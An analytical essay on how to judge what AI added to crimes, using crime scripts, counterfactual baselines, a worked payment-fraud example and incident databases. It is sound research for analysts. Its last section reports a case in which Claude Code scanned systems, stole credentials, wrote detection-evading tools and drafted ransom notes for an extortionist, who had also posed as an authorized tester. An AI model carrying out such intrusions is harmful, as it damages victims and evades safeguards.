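# Judging what AI added to real crimes, step by step

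## Crime scripts and the idea of marginal contribution

Offenders use artificial intelligence for much the same reasons as everyone else, either to save effort or to do something they cannot do themselves. The difference matters when judging what AI has added to crime. A man with no skill at photo editing who uses an image generator to make a convincing fake nude of a colleague could not have made the picture without it. When a swindler who has sent the same fraudulent letter for years asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the chatbot probably adds nothing to the fraud. Both have committed an AI-involved crime, meaning a crime in which there is documentary evidence that the offender used an AI system at one or more steps, however much or little difference it made.

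Telling such cases apart takes two ideas. The first, from criminology, is the crime script, an ordered account of the actions, decisions and resources a crime requires, from preparation to aftermath. The second, from a dispute about the release of AI models, is to ask what a technology adds to what people could already do. For a single crime, AI's marginal contribution is the difference between what happened with AI and what the same offender would have achieved with the best alternative available.

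### Cornish's proposal

*The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, published by the criminologist Derek Cornish in 1994, introduced the crime script, which borrows a concept from cognitive science to describe how people commit crimes. Cornish was writing for a school called situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding by changing the circumstances in which they happen. It leaves aside why some people become criminals, and its methods don't require identifying the offender first. Cornish and Clarke (2003) later sorted these methods into 25 techniques, including steering-column locks and better street lighting.

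Obstructing a crime in this way requires detailed knowledge of how it is carried out, and Cornish complained that researchers mostly lacked it. They knew a fair amount about how burglars choose houses but rather little about what burglars do beforehand or afterwards. Professional interests also skewed what was known. Cornish noted that in organized car theft, police studied closely how thieves disguise a stolen vehicle, because detection is their job, but gave less attention to facts that might help prevent the theft.

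Cornish took his remedy from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were working on computer programs that could understand stories. They had argued in 1977 that people store their knowledge of routine events in something like a theatrical script. Their favorite example was a restaurant, where the customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the check, pays and leaves. Early events make later ones possible, and the script has roles, props and locations. It also has variants, called tracks, because a fast-food counter and an expensive dining room call for different behavior. Cornish cared less about whether people have scripts in their heads than about using them to set out a sequence of actions. He also saw that the analogy is imperfect, because diners and waiters cooperate, while the other people in a crime have usually not agreed to their parts. An offender's script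 therefore has to allow for resistance and bad luck.

Cornish proposed a "universal script" of standard scenes to help analysts write such scripts. Hutchings and Pastrana list nine of these scenes in *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of an online fraud in which offenders pose as partners in paid sexual chats. The scenes have awkward names, so the example below illustrates them with a suburban burglary. It is adapted from Leclerc and Morgenthaler's *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, which uses a later template with ten steps.

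| Scene | What the offender is doing | In a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Getting ready, usually somewhere else | Finds tools, a van and a partner; picks a district |
| Entry | Getting into the setting | Drives into the neighborhood |
| Pre-condition | Waiting for the right conditions | Loiters without attracting notice |
| Instrumental pre-condition | Choosing a target | Compares houses for reward and risk |
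| Instrumental initiation | Starting on the target | Approaches one house and checks whether anyone is home |
| Instrumental actualization | Getting past the last obstacle | Breaks in |
| Doing | Carrying out the main act | Takes the goods |
| Post-condition | Dealing with the immediate aftermath | Loads the van and drives off |
| Exit | Leaving the setting | Leaves the neighborhood |

Each action or decision in the right-hand column is a step. Storing and selling the goods would be another script, joined to the end of this one.

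A fixed list of scenes helps an analyst notice gaps in an account of a crime. If a burglar doesn't mention his preparation, an analyst working only from what he said may never notice the omission. Checking his account against the nine scenes makes it obvious. The list is also useful when a crime involved a chatbot, because a saved conversation may cover only one scene.

Cornish also argued that offenders can usually play a scene in more than one way, which is perhaps the most useful point in his paper for judging AI. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which he divided into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If thieves have only two methods for each of these five scenes, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 routes to the same result, although he expected offenders to settle on a few that work. In these terms, an AI system is one more way of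 playing a scene. Without it, the offender may give up or switch to a method that is slower, more expensive or just as good.

Two schemes from computer security resemble crime scripts. The cyber kill chain, which the defense company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the intruder's goal. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, grouped by tactical purpose. Both are for people who defend networks, and both concentrate on what the attacker does to computers. A crime script also covers the rest of the crime. In a script of ransomware attacks that Leclerc and Morgenthaler summarize, the offenders form a group, hire developers, put pressure on the victim, launder the payment and divide it. Scripts can also describe crimes that may not involve computers, such as stabbings.

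### How analysts build scripts, and how good the results are

According to Cornish, analysts can build a crime script by asking offenders to recount particular crimes, preferably including failed ones, or by piecing an account together from several sources. In practice they use whatever sources are available. One of the phishing scripts that Leclerc and Morgenthaler review came from phone taps and interviews with the investigators of a single criminal organization, and the ransomware script came from Dutch court documents and interviews with experts. Hutchings and Pastrana used 6,519 posts from an underground forum where offenders had written tutorials for one another.

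Each kind of source for a crime script leaves something out. Court files cover only offenders who were caught. Offenders who write tutorials have reasons to withhold their best methods, and some forum members in Hutchings and Pastrana's study openly advised doing so. A script drawn from several kinds of source is therefore generally more reliable, provided the analyst records which source supports which step.

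The fullest check on crime scripting is a systematic review of the literature from 1994 to 2016 in Hashem Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*. He found 100 original scripts in 61 publications, covering 62 types of crime. Eleven of the publications gave no information about their data. Most researchers had worked by intuition rather than a recognized procedure, and none had described their work fully enough for someone else to repeat it. Validation was even weaker. One team had tried out its script on child sex trafficking in a brainstorming session about countermeasures, but without a comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the script had helped. Dehghanniri concluded that in more than two decades, no one appeared to have tested empirically what scripting contributes.

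He then ran two experiments. In one, 21 Dutch students with brief training each wrote a script of an armed shop robbery from the same 33-second silent security video. All the scripts captured the main stages to some extent, but they varied widely in completeness. In the other, three groups wrote scripts of a bank card theft after receiving different information about what the scripts were for. The results suggest that people select the details that fit the purpose they have in mind.

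That second result should worry anyone who scripts a crime to find AI's part in it. An analyst looking for AI may well describe the steps that involved it in detail and compress the rest into a line or two, which will make the AI seem to have run the whole crime. The students were novices, and experienced analysts might do better. But few people have much experience. Of the 341 authors in Dehghanniri's review, 73 percent had only one publication.

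*Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) reports that few researchers who write scripts of online crime keep to Cornish's nine categories and that some use as few as three, which makes their scripts hard to compare. Cornish's distinction between props and locations also blurs online, since a messaging app can be both the offender's tool and the place where he meets the victim. The paper repeats crime scientist Hervé Borrion's 2013 judgment that confidence in a script is "almost entirely based on the analyst's credibility".

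Scripts are still useful for arranging evidence, but they are a poor substitute for it. A step that the analyst filled in from general knowledge of burglary remains a guess, even if it fits well with the other steps.

### Marginal risk

A crime script lists the steps of a crime but does not show how much a particular tool mattered at any of them. Judging that requires comparing the offender's use of the tool with a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for such comparisons in a policy debate. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. A model is open when its developer lets the public download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After that, the developer cannot take the model back and has no easy way to see how people use it.

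Critics warned that open models would help people make bioweapons, run scams and spread disinformation. Defenders replied that people could already do most of this. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were not addressing each other's arguments because they had not agreed on what to compare open models with. They argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what society already faces from closed models or older technology such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from threat modeling in computer security.

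1. Identify the threat. Say what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk, that is, how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish the existing defenses, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones.
4. Produce evidence of marginal risk, given the answers so far. If a mail filter stops a fraudulent message regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it, machine authorship adds little.
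5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against this list, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, including targeted phishing, voice-cloning scams and biological weapons. Six of the studies were incomplete. The researchers note that an incomplete analysis may be correct in everything it covers, but cannot by itself show that open models increased the danger.

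In work on biological weapons, researchers found that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but that information was also available on the internet. In a summary published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, the authors call one MIT study a cautionary tale for leaving out this kind of comparison. Their paper adds that a lack of information may not be what stops would-be attackers. If a later step is the hard part, it is the bottleneck that limits the whole crime, and help with other steps adds little.

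Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for the job, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating it with open models, and defenders could use the same technology. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But someone could now adapt an open model to depict a specific person, and people with no expertise could then use it.

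The conclusion about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to the far stronger ones of late 2026. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the risk would change as capabilities and defenses did, but the same questions, in the same order, are still useful for judging newer models.

### From marginal risk to marginal contribution

Marginal risk concerns a whole society and, usually, the future. Judging a documented crime is a narrower task, but harder in one respect, because the crime happened once, with AI, and the analyst cannot observe what would have happened without it. The analyst therefore has to estimate a counterfactual baseline, which is what this offender would have done with search engines, manuals, bought tools or accomplices instead of AI.

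The conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. The man with the fake nude, for example, could not edit photographs, but he may have known someone who would have done it for a small fee. If so, AI saved him some money and let him avoid having a witness, but it did not make his crime possible. If he knew nobody, or would have been too ashamed to ask, then AI did make it possible. The software and the picture are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires facts about the man as well as a description of the software.

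AI can change a crime in three respects, which need separate names because they can move independently.

Feasibility is whether a particular offender could complete every necessary step of a crime. One missing step is enough to stop it, so a perfect plan of the house doesn't help a burglar who has no way through the door. Feasibility also depends on the offender's skill, so help that makes a novice capable of a crime may be useless to an expert.

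Scale is how many attempts an offender can make, or how many victims he can reach, with a given amount of time and money. A swindler who writes ten letters a day by hand and a thousand with a chatbot has gained scale, though he could already commit the fraud without it.

Success is the chance that an attempt, once begun, achieves its aim. Better prose might persuade a larger share of the letter's readers. But a thousand hasty letters might persuade a smaller share than ten careful ones did. Scale would then have increased while success fell, and the analyst has to look at both before saying whether the swindler is better off.

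All other AI use is incidental, meaning that the evidence does not show that it changed the crime's feasibility, scale or success. When the evidence is thin, an analyst may have to class a use as incidental even though it helped. The label therefore means that no effect has been shown, not that there was none. The definitions come before the scoring of individual steps because a score that mixes up scale and feasibility has no clear meaning.

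A count of AI-involved crimes does not measure AI's effect on crime. Suppose a country has 1,000 letter frauds in one year, 10 of them involving AI at some step, and 1,000 frauds of equal size the next year, 400 of them involving AI. The count has risen fortyfold. But if the additional offenders used AI only to correct their spelling, it had no effect on fraud, and the count rose because more people were using chatbots. The count can also understate AI's effect. An offender who uses AI to reach 50,000 people instead of 500 adds one to the total, the same as an offender who uses it to correct spelling.

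Counts also depend on record-keeping. Online fraud was the most frequently scripted type of crime in Dehghanniri's review, which he attributed partly to the breadth of the category and partly to how much computers log. Record-keeping similarly affects counts of crimes involving AI. A fraudster who uses a company's chatbot leaves a record that the company may find and report. If he runs an open model on his own machine, the developer usually sees nothing, and unless the police seize the machine or he talks, his crime enters the statistics as one without AI.

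## How to judge what AI added at each step of a crime

There is no established standard for combining a crime script with a counterfactual baseline to judge AI's part in a crime that has already happened. The procedure below combines the script from criminology, the comparison from the debate over open models, a formula from risk analysis, and tests of evidence that political scientists apply to single cases. No court or police force has adopted this combination, and nobody has checked whether two analysts who follow it reach the same answer. They probably would not always agree, since Dehghanniri found that people write very different scripts of the same robbery.

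### The procedure

1. Reconstruct the script. Include the steps that have nothing to do with computers. Note the source for each step, and label guesses as guesses.
2. Mark the steps with documented AI use. Keep steps where the records show that the offender worked without AI apart from steps for which no records survive.
3. Set the counterfactual baseline for this offender, and note the evidence for it.
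4. Judge the change at each step. Compare the AI-aided step with the baseline: could he have done it at all, how long would it have taken, and how likely was it to work?
5. Find the bottleneck. Look for it first without AI and then with it, because the two may differ.
6. Judge the whole crime. Decide whether AI changed its feasibility, scale or success, and by roughly how much, or whether the use was incidental.
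7. State confidence. Give one level for the claim that the offender used AI and another for the claim that it made a difference.

The order of work matters most at the beginning. It is safer to write the script from all the other evidence first and add the AI use afterwards, so that the chat log doesn't shape the script. It is safer to set the baseline the same way, because pages of a chatbot's explanations can make an offender look helpless without them, even if he had the same explanations in a book at home.

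The best evidence for the baseline is usually the offender's own past. If he ran the same fraud for three years before he opened a chatbot account, AI did not make the fraud feasible for him, though it may have increased its scale. Without such a history, the analyst has to work from the offender's own skills, money, contacts and equipment, not those of an average criminal. For example, a fraudster who grew up in Lyon needs no help writing to victims in French.

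The baseline must also account for what the offender was willing to do, since someone who could have hired an accomplice might have dropped the plan instead. Where the evidence leaves this open, the analyst can use two baselines, a weak one in which the offender has only search engines and manuals, and a strong one in which he can also buy tools and hire help. If AI's contribution looks large against both, the finding is fairly safe. If the contribution disappears against the strong baseline, the answer depends on whether he had anyone to hire, and the analyst can look for evidence of that next.

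### The arithmetic

It is tempting to give each step a score and add up the scores. That goes wrong because the steps of a crime depend on each other. For one offender over a fixed period, a better starting point is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

or H = N × p × L, where L is the average loss over the attempts that succeed. Let the subscript 1 stand for the crime with AI and 0 for the baseline. The ratio between them then splits into three factors:

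H₁ / H₀ = (N₁ / N₀) × (p₁ / p₀) × (L₁ / L₀)

N₁ / N₀ measures the change in scale, and p₁ / p₀ measures the change in success. L₁ / L₀ accounts for the possibility that AI may also lead an offender to richer or poorer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same factors for whole populations of attackers, with the number of attackers as a fourth.

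If the offender could not have completed some necessary step without AI, p₀ is zero, so the baseline harm is zero and the ratio is undefined. In that case the analyst should say that AI made the crime feasible and report the amount of harm instead of a ratio. Ratios are misleading when the baseline is tiny. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent is a tenfold increase, but the attempt still fails 99 times in 100.

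The chance of success is a product too:

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the chance that a step works, given that all the earlier steps have worked. For example, a victim is more likely to believe a message based on good research, so an analyst can't estimate the chance for each step from a different set of frauds and multiply the results.

AI adds little at a step that the offender already did well, however impressive its output. If a crime takes ten steps that each work 90 percent of the time, the whole crime succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Even perfecting one of those steps would multiply that chance by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. But if a step works only one time in ten, help with it could multiply the crime's chance of success by as much as ten.

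A tool that only makes each try faster can also raise the chance that a step succeeds, because the offender can fit in more tries. A step with a 20 percent chance of working on each try will work at least once in five independent tries about 67 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. This assumes that failed tries do not alert the victim or use up something the offender can't replace.

### A payment fraud, worked through

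In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, published a script of business email compromise. In this fraud, someone with authority to make payments receives a message, apparently from a superior in the same organization, asking for an urgent transfer. The Talos writer had seen an attempt against a small community sports club, which failed because the treasurer noticed that the tone was slightly off. The target was unusually small. Offenders have typically gone after larger businesses because researching a victim by hand takes time.

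The script has seven steps. In steps 1 to 4, the offender researches the crime, which includes identifying a victim, a person to impersonate and a pretext. The offender writes the message in step 5 and delivers it in step 6, and the victim decides whether to pay in step 7. According to Talos, AI can automate steps 1 to 4 and tailor the message in step 5.

Analysts choose how many steps to divide a crime into, so five steps out of seven may not be most of the crime. The Atlanta Fed's *Fighting Discipline with Discipline* (2019) divided the same fraud into five steps. A breakdown by the US Department of Justice includes a grooming step, in which offenders manipulate an employee by email or telephone for days or weeks. If grooming takes up much of the offender's time, faster research saves a smaller share of the time each attempt takes than the Talos script would suggest.

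Talos's seven numbered steps also end with the victim and leave out laundering, although its description of the fraud mentions that the offender must launder the money quickly, before anyone notices. The omission is reasonable in a script meant to show companies where they can interrupt an attack. But an analyst judging AI's contribution has to add laundering as an eighth step, because it may be the bottleneck.

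Talos gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose an offender has 1,600 working hours a year. Without AI, one attempt takes him 10 hours, 8 of them for research. AI cuts the research to half an hour and the whole attempt to 2.5 hours. His research produces a usable target half the time, half of his messages get through, and one in ten recipients pays. The chance that an attempt leads to a payment is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5 percent. His contacts can launder six payments a year.

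| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per year | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 |
| Hours per attempt | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Attempts | 160 | 640 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt brings a payment | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Payments | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Payments he can launder | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Completed frauds | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

AI has quadrupled the attempts but raised completed frauds only 1.5 times. Without AI, the bottleneck was the offender's time, most of which went on research. With AI it is laundering, where AI gave him no help. The three-factor formula gives the same result if an attempt succeeds only when the offender keeps the money. Success then falls from 2.5 percent to 6 / 640, about 0.94 percent, which is 0.375 times the baseline, and 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. (The table treats averages as certain. If payments vary at random, more than six victims will pay in some of the years without AI,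 and he will lose the excess. The average baseline then drops to about 3.8 and the ratio rises to about 1.6.)

Whether 1.5 is the right figure depends on what counts as harm. If the banks freeze the other ten payments and return them, only the six completed frauds count. If the victims lose that money anyway, 16 people have lost money and the ratio is 4. A sensible offender would probably stop at six payments. With AI, these take him 240 attempts and 600 hours, which leaves 1,000 hours free. He might well spend that time finding more people to launder money, so the ratio may not stay at 1.5 for long.

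Changing one number at a time shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose AI also makes the messages more persuasive, so that 15 percent of recipients pay instead of 10. The chance of a payment rises to 3.75 percent and the number of payments to 24, but he still completes six frauds. Suppose instead that the larger volume of mail makes delivery harder. Talos considers delivery the best point for disruption, because email providers can slow or block a sender with an unusual amount of outgoing mail. If only 20 percent of his messages get through instead of 50, the chance of a payment drops to 1 percent, and 640 attempts bring in about six payments.

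The estimate of what AI added depends just as much on the baseline, which is what he would have done without AI. To complete six frauds without AI, he would need 240 attempts at 10 hours each, or 2,400 hours, which is 800 more than he has. If he could have found a half-time helper, he would have completed six frauds anyway, and AI would have saved him the helper's share of the money but added no frauds.

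The average loss per successful fraud can also change, since Talos expects AI to shift this fraud from a few valuable targets to many smaller ones. Suppose the average loss falls from $40,000 to $10,000 and he has no trouble laundering the smaller sums. Sixteen frauds then cost the victims $160,000, the same as four did before. An analyst who reported only the total loss would miss that the number of victims had quadrupled.

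### Deciding what AI caused

Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The same test works for AI when an offender lacked only one skill and had no other way to get it, because the crime would not have happened without the AI.

The test works less well for the payment fraud. Without AI, the offender would still have completed four frauds a year instead of six, so AI did not make him a fraudster. Nobody can say which two of the six were the additional ones. With slower research he might have picked entirely different targets, in which case none of the actual victims would have been defrauded without AI. The test gives one answer for a particular victim and another for the offender's yearly total, so the analyst has to say which one the claim is about.

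Equally good substitutes cause a different problem for the but-for test. Suppose an offender has a chatbot translate his letters, and a rival company's free chatbot would have done it just as well. Neither chatbot passes the test, because he could have managed with the other, yet he would have been stuck if both had been unavailable. An analyst should therefore state exactly what the comparison removes. A company that wants to know what its own safeguards could have prevented should remove its own model and leave the rival's in place. Anyone who wants to know what AI added to the crime should remove both and leave the offender with a dictionary, a human translator and whatever else he could get. A company may be right that its own model made no difference, but that doesn't show that AI added nothing to the crime.

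The opposite problem arises when a crime has two necessary steps and the offender needs AI for both. Suppose he has to write a letter in a language he doesn't speak, then make a call in a cloned voice. The fraud fails if he lacks AI for either step, so AI's help with each one seems to deserve all the credit, for a total of 200 percent.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a standard way of dividing such credit in game theory in 1953. It takes every order in which the contributors could join, works out what each one adds on joining, and averages the results. Neither the letter nor the call achieves anything alone, so whichever comes second adds everything. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

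An equal split at least adds up to 100 percent, but it hides whether blocking one part would have stopped the crime. The two interchangeable chatbots would also get half each, since whichever came first would add everything and the other nothing. Yet blocking AI for the letter alone would have stopped the fraud, while blocking only one of the chatbots would not have stopped anything. The shares also depend on who is on the list. If an indispensable money launderer is added to the letter and the call, each of the three gets a third, so AI's share falls from all of the credit to two thirds, although AI did the same things as before.

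The payment fraud shows how unstable the shares can be. In the version where AI helps with both the research and the message, the offender gets 24 payments before laundering, compared with 4 with no AI, 16 with AI research alone and 6 with AI messages alone. AI research adds 12 payments if it is counted before AI messages and 18 if it is counted after, so its Shapley share is the average, 15. AI messages add 2 if counted first and 8 if counted second, for a share of 5. The two shares add up to the 20 additional payments.

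With the laundering limit, either kind of help alone raises completed frauds from 4 to 6, and having both adds no more. Each kind of help therefore gets a share of 1. Without the limit, the research help's share was three times the message help's. The limit makes them equal even though neither kind of help affected the laundering step.

For most purposes, it is better not to divide the credit among steps. The analyst can report AI's effect on the whole crime, then list the steps where removing AI would have prevented the crime or reduced it. Using ratios also avoids some of the argument over credit. As long as no limit applies, AI research multiplies payments by 4 and AI messages multiply them by 1.5, so together they multiply payments by 6, from 4 to 24. People need to agree on a rule only if they want to divide the 20 additional payments among the steps.

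### What the evidence in one case can show

Since nobody can run the crime again without AI, the evidence for all these estimates has to come from the case itself. Political scientists face the same difficulty with wars and elections, and some of them use process tracing, which means looking for evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from another. Collier's 2011 article *Understanding Process Tracing* sets out four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out a claim and whether passing confirms it. The examples in the table are for the claim that AI made a step feasible for a particular offender.

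| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | He bought a chatbot subscription a week before the crime |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated | He consulted the chatbot before he completed the step |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | His files show repeated failures, and the version that finally worked came from the chatbot |
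| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rival explanations eliminated | Eliminated | A full record of his efforts shows every alternative failing and only AI working |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer. One clue is that the dog did nothing in the night, which suggests it knew the person who took the horse. Collier classes this as a straw in the wind, since it points toward the trainer without proving anything. Several such clues together can be important evidence.

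The strength of a test depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst begins with a 50 percent belief that AI made a step feasible. In a hoop test, the timing of the chats might fit in 98 percent of cases where such a claim is true and 50 percent of cases where it is false. If the timing fits, the analyst's belief should rise to about 66 percent, and if it doesn't, it should fall to about 4 percent. In a smoking-gun test, files of failed attempts might turn up in 30 percent of the true cases and 2 percent of the false ones. Finding them should raise the analyst's belief from 50 to about 94 percent, but not finding them should lower it only to about 42 percent, because many people delete their failures or never save them.

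Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, since the same fact can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the analyst knows. For example, the timing of the chats can eliminate a claim only if the log is complete. If the offender had a second account or borrowed someone's phone, the lack of chats in the log before the crime doesn't eliminate any claim.

The strength of evidence also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A complete chat log may be near-conclusive evidence that the offender used AI but only weak evidence that AI made a difference. Even the evidence of use is often weak. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft found signs "consistent with" AI assistance in a large invoice fraud. These signs make AI use more plausible but don't show what the fraudsters would have sent without it.

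Even the smoking gun in the table, the offender's repeated failures, shows only that he had not managed the step on his own. He might have managed it a month later or paid someone to do it. An analyst would also need evidence about those alternatives, such as messages in which he asks for help and everyone refuses. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter, but it is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

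An interruption may be the nearest thing to it. Suppose a company closes the offender's account halfway through the crime, and he stops until he has a new one. If he stopped for a day, he may have found it easier to wait. Stopping for six months would be much stronger evidence that he had no good alternative.

Claims that AI increased the scale of a crime call for different records, starting with the offender's output before and after he began using AI. If he went from sending 10 fraudulent messages a week to 40, AI may be the reason, but he may also have lost his job that month and had more time. The analyst should check his working hours before attributing the increase to AI.

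The assessment can then state a confidence level for each claim. For the payment fraud, it might read, "We have high confidence that he used AI for research, based on the chat log. We have moderate confidence that his attempts rose at least threefold, based on his sent mail. We have low confidence that completed frauds rose by half, because the laundering limit comes from one accomplice's testimony." A single overall grade would hide that the claim most people care about is the weakest.

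### What incident databases record

Several organizations collect reports of harm involving AI, and these collections are an obvious place to look for cases. Most of the collections record whether AI was involved, which is much easier to establish than what it added.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds its cases in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort the reports into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms. The word "indirectly" makes this definition very broad. A robbery planned with a chatbot's help could meet it even if the robber would have committed the same robbery without the chatbot.

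Each entry in the OECD's monitor has an AI-generated explanation of why it qualifies. Some of these explanations describe AI's role as "pivotal", a word that does not appear in the monitor's definition of an incident. For example, the explanation for *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* describes AI's role as pivotal "as it provides information that facilitates these harms". In ordinary English, a factor is pivotal if the outcome depended on it. The explanation shows only that the information was useful, because it does not compare what the chatbots provided with what these groups could have learned from manuals or experienced members.

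The OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge, Increasing Financial Harm and Public Concern* (2026) has the same problem, and it also has no single offender for whom anyone could set a baseline. Its explanation calls AI systems "pivotal in enabling these scams", but the entry describes a general rise in fraud, especially in Britain and Australia. The OECD says its entries do not represent its official views, and a broad definition is useful for tracking incidents, which is the monitor's purpose, but readers would be wrong to take "pivotal" as a finding about cause.

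Editors at the AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, apply a stricter rule. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to apply a rough but-for test by asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. The guide also tells editors to generally leave out aggregate claims that do not describe an identifiable event, which would probably exclude the OECD's entry on the surge in scams.

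This question is the closest that any of these collections comes to a counterfactual baseline, but it only decides whether a case is included. A crime that AI made possible and one that it made somewhat easier can both qualify, and AI need not be the main cause. Editors could also disagree about what "in substantially the same way" means. If a fraudster would have stolen the same sum with a letter he wrote himself, one editor might say that the harm would have been the same, and another that it would have come about differently. The database also records public allegations of harm without independently establishing every fact in them.

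The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, has also labeled some of the same incidents. The coding guide, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, has a field for whether the technology has a clear link to the harm. Annotators answer yes, no or maybe, and a yes requires, among other things, that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". This test compares what the AI system did with what it should have done, which is the right comparison for a self-driving car that hit someone. It is not enough for a chatbot that helped a fraudster, because he might have turned to another source if the chatbot had refused.

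Larger datasets don't fill the gap. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a collection of incidents from hundreds of millions of news and other records. A language model extracts details of each incident, such as the AI system, the people involved, the cause, what happened and how severe the harm was. None of the fields covers what the people involved could have done without AI. News reports seldom include that information, so a field for it would probably stay empty most of the time.

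Severity ratings are particularly easy to misread as measures of what AI added. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the harm in each incident on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories. If a murderer had asked a chatbot for a hardware store's opening hours, the killing would rate as far more severe than a fake nude that its maker could not have produced without AI, even though AI added nothing to the killing.

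## AI companies' reports of intrusion and extortion

AI companies hold some of the best records of criminals using AI. Anthropic has published several collections of cases in which people used its Claude models to break into computer networks. The most detailed, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators can often show what Claude did at a given step, sometimes to within a few hours. They have far less evidence about what the offender could have done without it.

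### What a provider can see

A provider can read the offender's prompts and the model's answers. When the offender uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the record also includes the commands the agent runs on a computer and their results. During an intrusion, those results can show parts of the victim's network as the intruder found it.

The record covers only the offender's use of the model, so it leaves out commands typed by hand, conversations with accomplices and work given to another company's AI. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for influence campaigns, saying it loses visibility once an operation goes live. A similar gap is a problem in extortion cases, because the victim decides whether to pay, and the offender launders the money, outside the chatbot. Investigators can ask victims, other companies and the authorities what happened next, but Anthropic reports no ransom payment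 in any of the cases below.

Offenders also tell models things that may not be true. One told Claude he was an authorized security tester. Others broke into an energy company and then claimed they could remotely control the current to electric cars charging at customers' homes. The log proves only that they said so, and Anthropic rightly reports it as a claim.

An offender's skill is even harder to judge from a log. Someone who asks for a program may be unable to write it or may just want it sooner, as many professional programmers do, and the two requests look alike. Information about the offender's past would help to distinguish them, but it is often missing. Several offenders used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model and charge the cost to an account, so their activity appears to the provider under the legitimate customer's name.

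Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. It says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so readers can't use them to estimate how often AI makes a difference to an intrusion. Anthropic probably wouldn't have included a would-be hacker who asked Claude about an error message and then gave up.

### The extortion of at least 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an offender who used Claude Code to steal organizations' data and then threatened to expose it. Within a month, the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organizations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The table shows what the offender did and what Claude did, as far as Anthropic's account makes this clear.

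| Step | The offender | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Supplied a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story | Used the file as context in every session |
| Finding targets | Took whatever opportunities the search produced | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results |
| Getting in and moving around | Directed live intrusions | Examined networks, extracted credentials and advised on gaining wider control |
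| Avoiding detection | Asked for disguised tools, and for new ones when some failed | Wrote and revised them |
| Taking data | Set the aim of finding what would be worth most | Extracted the records and organized them |
| Making the demand | Put ransom notes on the victims' machines | Studied the victims' finances, proposed sums and wrote the notes |
| Collecting and laundering money | Not reported | Not reported |

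The middle column contains less than the right-hand one, as one would expect of a script drawn from Claude's own records. If the offender and a friend chose among the 17 victims, for example, the table would not show it.

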